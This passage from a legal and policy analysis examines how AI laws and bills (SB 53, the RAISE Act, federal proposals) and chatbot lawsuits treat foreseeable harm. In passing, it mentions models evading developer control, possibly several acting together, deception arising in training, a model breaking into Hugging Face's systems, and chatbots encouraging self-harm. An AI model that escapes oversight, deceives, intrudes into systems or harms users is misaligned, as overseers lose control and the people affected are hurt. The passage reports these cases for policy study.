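- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
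- evaded the control of its developer or user

Even if a model gave wrong medicine doses that killed 60 patients in one hospital, the deaths would not meet this definition, because a wrong answer is not one of the three. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

Because the definition of catastrophic risk includes the word "foreseeable", every duty that refers to catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks. Those duties can cover risks the developer hasn't identified, so in principle a developer can't avoid them by not looking, but the developer decides how to look. The law sets numerical thresholds for the size of a catastrophe but not for its likelihood, so one company might regard a one-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as material and another might not.

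### When the framework omits a risk

If a developer's framework covers weapons and cyberattacks but not models that evade control, the attorney general could argue that it is incomplete, because evading control is one of the three kinds of catastrophic risk in SB 53. The developer could probably fix this by adding a page on how it watches for such behaviour, since the law sets no minimum standard for the tests or the safeguards.

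A harder case is a framework that covers all three kinds but misses a particular danger. For example, the developer might test whether one AI agent can escape its controls, but not whether several can do so by working together. If it follows its framework, it has kept its promise, and the law does not separately require it to have considered groups. It must still review the framework every year. If an incident causes serious harm, it must generally report it within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if it learned of the danger, it could not publish a report implying there was none.

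SB 53 imposes no duty on the developer for risks outside its definition, such as wrong doses, though an injured patient can still sue for negligence.

This arrangement favours developers that promise less. A developer that promises 1,000 biology tests and runs all of them has complied with the law, while one that promises 30,000 and runs 20,000 has broken it. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. It concludes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately.

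Publication still has some value, because victims can cite one developer's framework in a negligence case against a competitor that overlooked the same danger. That possibility may influence developers more than SB 53's own penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the framework duty covers, those with $500 million in revenue.

### New York's RAISE Act

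New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
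|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for such models | As in SB 53 |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage | As in SB 53 |
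| Form of duty | General duty of care, with prescriptive rules and audits | Disclosure, and risk management on the developer's own terms | Ban on unreasonably risky releases, with risk management and disclosure | As in SB 53 |
| What the developer must foresee | Critical harm from the model and most modified copies | Catastrophic risks, by methods it chooses | Critical harm, including some misuse by others | As in SB 53 |
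| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The original RAISE Act explicitly addressed misuse. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities, and reasonable measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. This test answers Li's objection more fully than SB 1047 did, but it may excuse developers too easily. Read literally, "probable" would exclude nearly every catastrophe, because even a very dangerous release would be unlikely to lead to a massacre. A developer could foresee a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people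 and still say that the attack was not a probable consequence.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Under all of these state laws and bills, whether a developer is covered depends partly on how much computation it used to train a model. In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan say they think this is a poor way to decide whom to regulate. They would apply the rules to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing broadly capable AI, and the rules would cover the company's activities as a whole.

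Their first reason is that training computation is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming, and almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models like o1 also perform better when they have more time to work on a question, and a measure of training computation does not capture this. Training computation is also hard to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computation that another model used to produce the training data. If two states decided differently, the law might cover a model in one state but not the other.

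Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a law applied instead to models with dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. A duty limited to "identified" risks has the same problem.

Some dangers also come from a developer's conduct or from several models working together, rather than from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might have one model that is a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has the knowledge but can't act on it. Each could pass a test alone even if the two were dangerous together. Or it might run 50 small models as a team. If each took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, none would cross the 10²⁶ threshold, though their combined training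 would total 25 times the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are just as critical of rules that regulate particular uses of AI. Deception may develop during training, and a customer can seldom detect it. Legislators would also have to predict the risky uses of a technology that may create new kinds of work. If they define those uses broadly to avoid missing any, they burden ordinary businesses. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill on AI in important decisions, might have required a small employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

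The proposed alternative is to regulate AI developers as well as their models, much as American regulators supervise banks as well as financial products. Banks are supervised this way because a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Applying the rules only to companies that spend above a threshold would also spare start-ups, and the threshold would need less frequent revision because large companies change more slowly than models do.

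The proposal reduces how much legislators have to foresee, but it would miss, for example, a small company that downloads a powerful open model and strips out its safeguards, because that company would be nowhere near the $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and uses may still be useful. They don't choose among the possible duties, so a legislature could combine their trigger with anything from a disclosure rule to strict safety standards. SB 53 partly adopts their approach by adding a revenue test to its computing threshold.

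### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft could override the laws on frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards, with independent audits, incident reports and duties that increased with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

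By December the position had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Form of duty | Who must foresee what |
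|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Risk management and disclosure, with independent evaluation but no binding federal safety standards | Developers and evaluators look for catastrophic risks, and the government must recognise when to block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Prescriptive, since the developer needs approval before release | Independent evaluators and the regulator judge what a model may do before anyone uses it |
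| SAFE AI Act draft | Government safety standards, with risk management, disclosure and liability | Regulators anticipate dangers when they write the standards and test models, but liability covers actions the developer did not intend |

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Regulators could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. This would reduce the need to foresee what a much stronger model might do, because each increase in capability would be smaller.

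The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On this description, a victim would not have to prove that the developer should have foreseen the action, which is similar to Rhode Island's S0358. The provision seems to cover the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. It is less clear whether it covers a wrong dose, because although the patient is a third party, the model only gave a number and a nurse acted on it. The final wording will have to settle whether a harmful answer counts as an action. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

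A foreseeability requirement can also limit when the government may intervene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which officials could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses similar numbers, but there they help define what a developer must plan for. The word "imminent" would matter most in Anthropic's draft. Officials who expected criminals to need a year to turn a model's advice into a weapon might have to let the release go ahead, and they could not recall downloaded copies once the risk became imminent.

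The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe its emergency power as covering a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would also require models to meet safety standards. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and minimum requirements that states could exceed (published by ARI, 2026).

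The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that it has not passed by then. Hashim and colleagues also warn that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in March 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until about September 2028.

### The White House Accord

For now, the federal government relies on informal pressure and voluntary promises. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of some Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

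According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The Accord thus contains prescriptive and risk-management commitments, but no legal duties. The companies and their auditors have to decide which risks to look for.

An auditor can check whether a company does what it has promised, and may notice risks that its staff have missed. But minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so companies will have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

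## How courts have treated foreseeability in lawsuits over chatbots

While American legislators debate new duties for developers, people who blame chatbots for deaths and other harm have been suing under existing law. Few of these cases have got far. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If the case survives, the claimant still has to prove the allegations, unless the parties settle first and leave them untested.

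| Case | Harm | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death of a 14-year-old user | Allowed to proceed, then settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Death of a 16-year-old user | Pending, with no verdict |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Death of a user who had killed his mother | Allowed to proceed alongside a related state case |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | False accusations | Allowed to proceed |
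| *Walters v. OpenAI* | False accusation | Judgment for OpenAI without a trial |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Death and injury of bystanders | Jury verdict against Tesla |

The Tesla case concerns driver assistance, not a foundation model, but it is the only one in the table that a jury has decided.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest ruling on foreseeability is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, in April 2023. Garcia alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and that his mental health and schoolwork declined. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging with one of those characters. At the time, app stores rated the app suitable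 for 12-year-olds.

Character Technologies, which trained the model and ran the app, argued that it owed Sewell no duty of care. Garcia first replied that the company controlled the app. The judge found this insufficient because Florida law normally imposes a duty to prevent suicide only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital.

Garcia's second argument succeeded. Under a 1992 decision of Florida's highest court, anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" has a duty to take care if they are in a position to control the risk. The judge found that Garcia had made many allegations that the defendants knew about the app's dangers. If these were true, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app.

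The judge thus described the risk broadly, much as Abungu says courts should when they consider duty. Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have predicted a boy's attachment to a particular character. Under the 1992 decision, the specific injury matters later, when the court considers proximate cause. The company could still have argued at that stage that it could not have foreseen this death.

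The company also argued that the product liability claims failed because its app was a service. The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its design, not from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content or report problems. She also objected to characters that imitated human mannerisms, such as saying "uhm".

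This distinction works well for age checks but less well for mannerisms, which are both a design choice and part of what the model writes. It would also complicate the wrong-dose example, because the dose is information and a patient would probably have to blame a design choice, such as letting the model answer without consulting a drug database.

The defendants' broadest argument was that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole case. The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

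Google and Character.AI settled this case and several other families' cases in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give claimants false hope, and the settlement left open whether he was right.

### Google as the supplier of a component

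Garcia also sued Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked on a language model called LaMDA. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left that November and started Character.AI. Google later supplied the company with computing services. In August 2024 Google rehired the founders and bought a licence to the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

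Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it played a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. The judge held that the app's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly, would not make Google a supplier. But she let the claim proceed because Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. Google denied the allegations, telling Reuters that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Futurism.

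The ruling gives claimants a way to sue an upstream developer for harm caused by someone else's application, but Google's alleged involvement was unusually close. The judge contrasted Google's services, which she understood to be tailored to Character Technologies, with those Twitter offers to everyone. A developer that sells thousands of firms the same access to its model could argue that it is more like Twitter. But its model would clearly be a component of the application, which was the part of Garcia's claim that Google disputed.

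### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024 to help with schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI in California for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that the chatbot encouraged their son and instructed him in self-harm, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

The Raines blame several of OpenAI's choices. They say that its moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet nothing stopped the conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their claim that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology in conversations about self-harm. In a later version of the complaint, they alleged that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to refuse such conversations with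 one to continue them. Adam used GPT-4o, but he died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update that it later withdrew.

If OpenAI could block copyrighted text, it could probably have blocked more conversations about suicide at little cost. It is harder to say whether this would have been safer, because a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. The parents would need expert evidence about which response a careful developer would have chosen.

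OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having had suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). It also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms prohibited people under 18 from using it without a parent's consent, and prohibited anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

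Misuse is a difficult defence when it is predictable. California's standard jury instructions require the manufacturer to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable". OpenAI's terms are evidence that it expected some people to do what it prohibited. The 100 directions to seek help support OpenAI's claim to have taken precautions, but they also show that the system often detected the danger. OpenAI's argument about causation seems stronger, since the parents must prove that different safeguards would have saved a boy who was already at risk. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that causation will be the main dispute in such cases.

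In February 2026 a California judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still in dispute (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). If the court decides it is a service, the families can still sue for negligence but will have to prove that a careful developer would have done more.

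A newer California case resembles the wrong-dose example. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). This kind of harm is easy to foresee, so the hard part for the parents will probably be showing what OpenAI should have done differently and that doing it would have saved their daughter.

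### Harm to people who were not using the chatbot

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims' families are suing OpenAI, alleging that it had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). The families call the attack "an entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices", according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*.

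In a separate case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and that it had no duty to warn anybody. Both cases involve a foreseeable kind of harm, since any developer with hundreds of millions of users can expect a few to plan violence. But a developer can report a user to the police only if it has reason to suspect that person. The families in the Tumbler Ridge case can point to a flagged account as such a reason.

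A flag alone may be weak evidence, however. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of them are planning an attack, and an automated system detects 90 of these but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. A company that reported everyone flagged would overwhelm the police and expose many harmless conversations. The flag therefore matters less than what OpenAI's staff learned when they looked at the account.

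*Lyons* concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate is suing in state court, and his own estate is suing in federal court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss the federal case in favor of the state case. The ruling addressed which court should hear the claims and did not decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen either death.

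Courts can also act before anyone is hurt. That same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order was temporary and did not rule on past harm. It was also easy to carry out, because OpenAI hosts the model and someone had identified both the user and the danger.

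A chatbot can also harm someone by making false statements about them. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation claim against Google over its chatbot Bard, which he says falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents and postponed the new questions about AI.

In May 2025, OpenAI won a similar case, *Walters*, on the merits. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, and because Walters had not shown what more a careful company would have done. The judge also refused to treat releasing a system known to make mistakes as negligence in itself,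 since that would amount to strict liability. The foreseeability of the errors was therefore not enough to make OpenAI liable.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The jury in *Benavides* had to divide fault between a careless driver and Tesla, which could expect some drivers to be careless. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

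Tesla blamed McGee, who had also been pressing the accelerator. The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. After the fatal 2016 crash, federal accident investigators had recommended that Tesla and other car makers address both problems.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

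0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

The verdict against Tesla does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a jury may hold a company partly responsible for an accident even when the user was mostly to blame. A nurse who stops checking a chatbot's doses because they are nearly always right behaves much like a driver who stops watching the road. But Tesla made both the software and the car, and knew what they were for. The maker of a medicines assistant is in a similar position, whereas the developer of the underlying model may not know that hospitals use it.

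### What claimants use as proof

Claimants rarely have access to a developer's records when they first sue, so they begin with what is already public. Garcia relied on Google employees' concern that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. Her complaint supported this by quoting a 2021 research paper co-written by Google employees. In her testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) also cited interviews in which a Character.AI founder discussed the technology.

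Published research helps show what any careful developer should have known, so claimants can use it even against a company that did no research itself. An internal warning shows what one company actually knew. More specifically, a flagged account may show that the company knew about a danger from a particular person.

Developers can also learn about possible harms from earlier lawsuits. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) cites an NPR count of more than 30 cases over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users before September 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October. These accusations do not prove that a chatbot caused the harm, but a developer that has read dozens of them will struggle to say it never considered that one could.

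### Whether lawsuits punish developers for investigating

If internal warnings help claimants, a developer might prefer not to look for problems. Whether this would protect it depends on the legal claim.

| Claim | What the claimant must generally show about knowledge | Does it help the developer not to investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective design | Usually nothing | Little |
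| Negligence | The developer knew or should have known of the danger | Only by making this harder to prove |
| Helping someone else commit a wrong | The developer actually knew of the wrong | Yes |
| Punitive damages | The developer knowingly or recklessly disregarded the danger | Often |

The *Garcia* ruling illustrates the third row. Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge, and the judge let it proceed largely because of Google's internal research. A company that had never studied its chatbot's dangers would have been safer from this claim. That result is perverse, because Google had investigated the risk and refused to release its own model, although it allegedly helped others release a similar one.

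In negligence cases, much depends on what the developer does with its findings. Suppose that a fault will cause €10 million of injuries and that, without internal research, claimants have a 30% chance of winning. The developer can expect to pay €3 million. If a study of the fault raises the claimants' chance to 60%, the expected cost is:

- €6 million if the developer does nothing
- €3 million if it prevents half of the injuries
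- €1.2 million if it prevents 80% of them

The study therefore pays off only if the developer can prevent enough injuries beyond the first half to cover the cost of the study and the repair. These invented figures suggest the worry is most serious for faults that developers can detect but not repair. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument about models that are useful to hackers.

Public disclosure carries a similar risk. About a month after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, four advocacy groups cited it in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups also cited reports that several companies were investigating thousands of incidents in which models had acted without human control. Although the groups want a court order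 rather than damages, a company's lawyers may still conclude that it should publish less. No good measure exists yet of whether developers have cut back on research or disclosure.

American law already protects some safety work from being used in this way. In federal court, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. Many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. Congress has gone further for transport accidents by barring anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

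Legislators could similarly protect the reports developers send to a regulator, while letting claimants obtain the underlying logs and test results. A broader protection would be unfair to families like Garcia's, who need a company's records to prove what it knew. Courts could also reduce the problem by giving developers credit for acting on what they found, as the Georgia judge did for OpenAI.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

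Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December it said that a buyer had won its platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

People with unsettled claims against a bankrupt company normally have to stop their lawsuits and wait with its other creditors. If $20 million of the sale price remained after legal costs and secured loans, and injured people and other ordinary creditors were owed $200 million, each would receive 10 cents on the dollar. A family with a $10 million claim would get $1 million, plus whatever an insurer paid. The buyer in such a sale can often acquire the business free of most earlier claims, so the app could keep earning money for its new owner while the people it had injured went largely unpaid.

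Ramakrishnan's example of a developer that cannot pay involved a $200 billion disaster, but claims over a few deaths can exhaust a much smaller company's money. This makes claims against upstream suppliers more important. If Google had not settled, Garcia could have continued her case against it despite Character.AI's bankruptcy, provided she could prove that Google had supplied a defective component or knowingly helped. A family harmed by an app would have a weaker claim against the model's developer if that developer had only sold the app ordinary access to the model. Compulsory insurance would help such families more reliably, because compensation would not depend on how closely a large company had worked with a small one.
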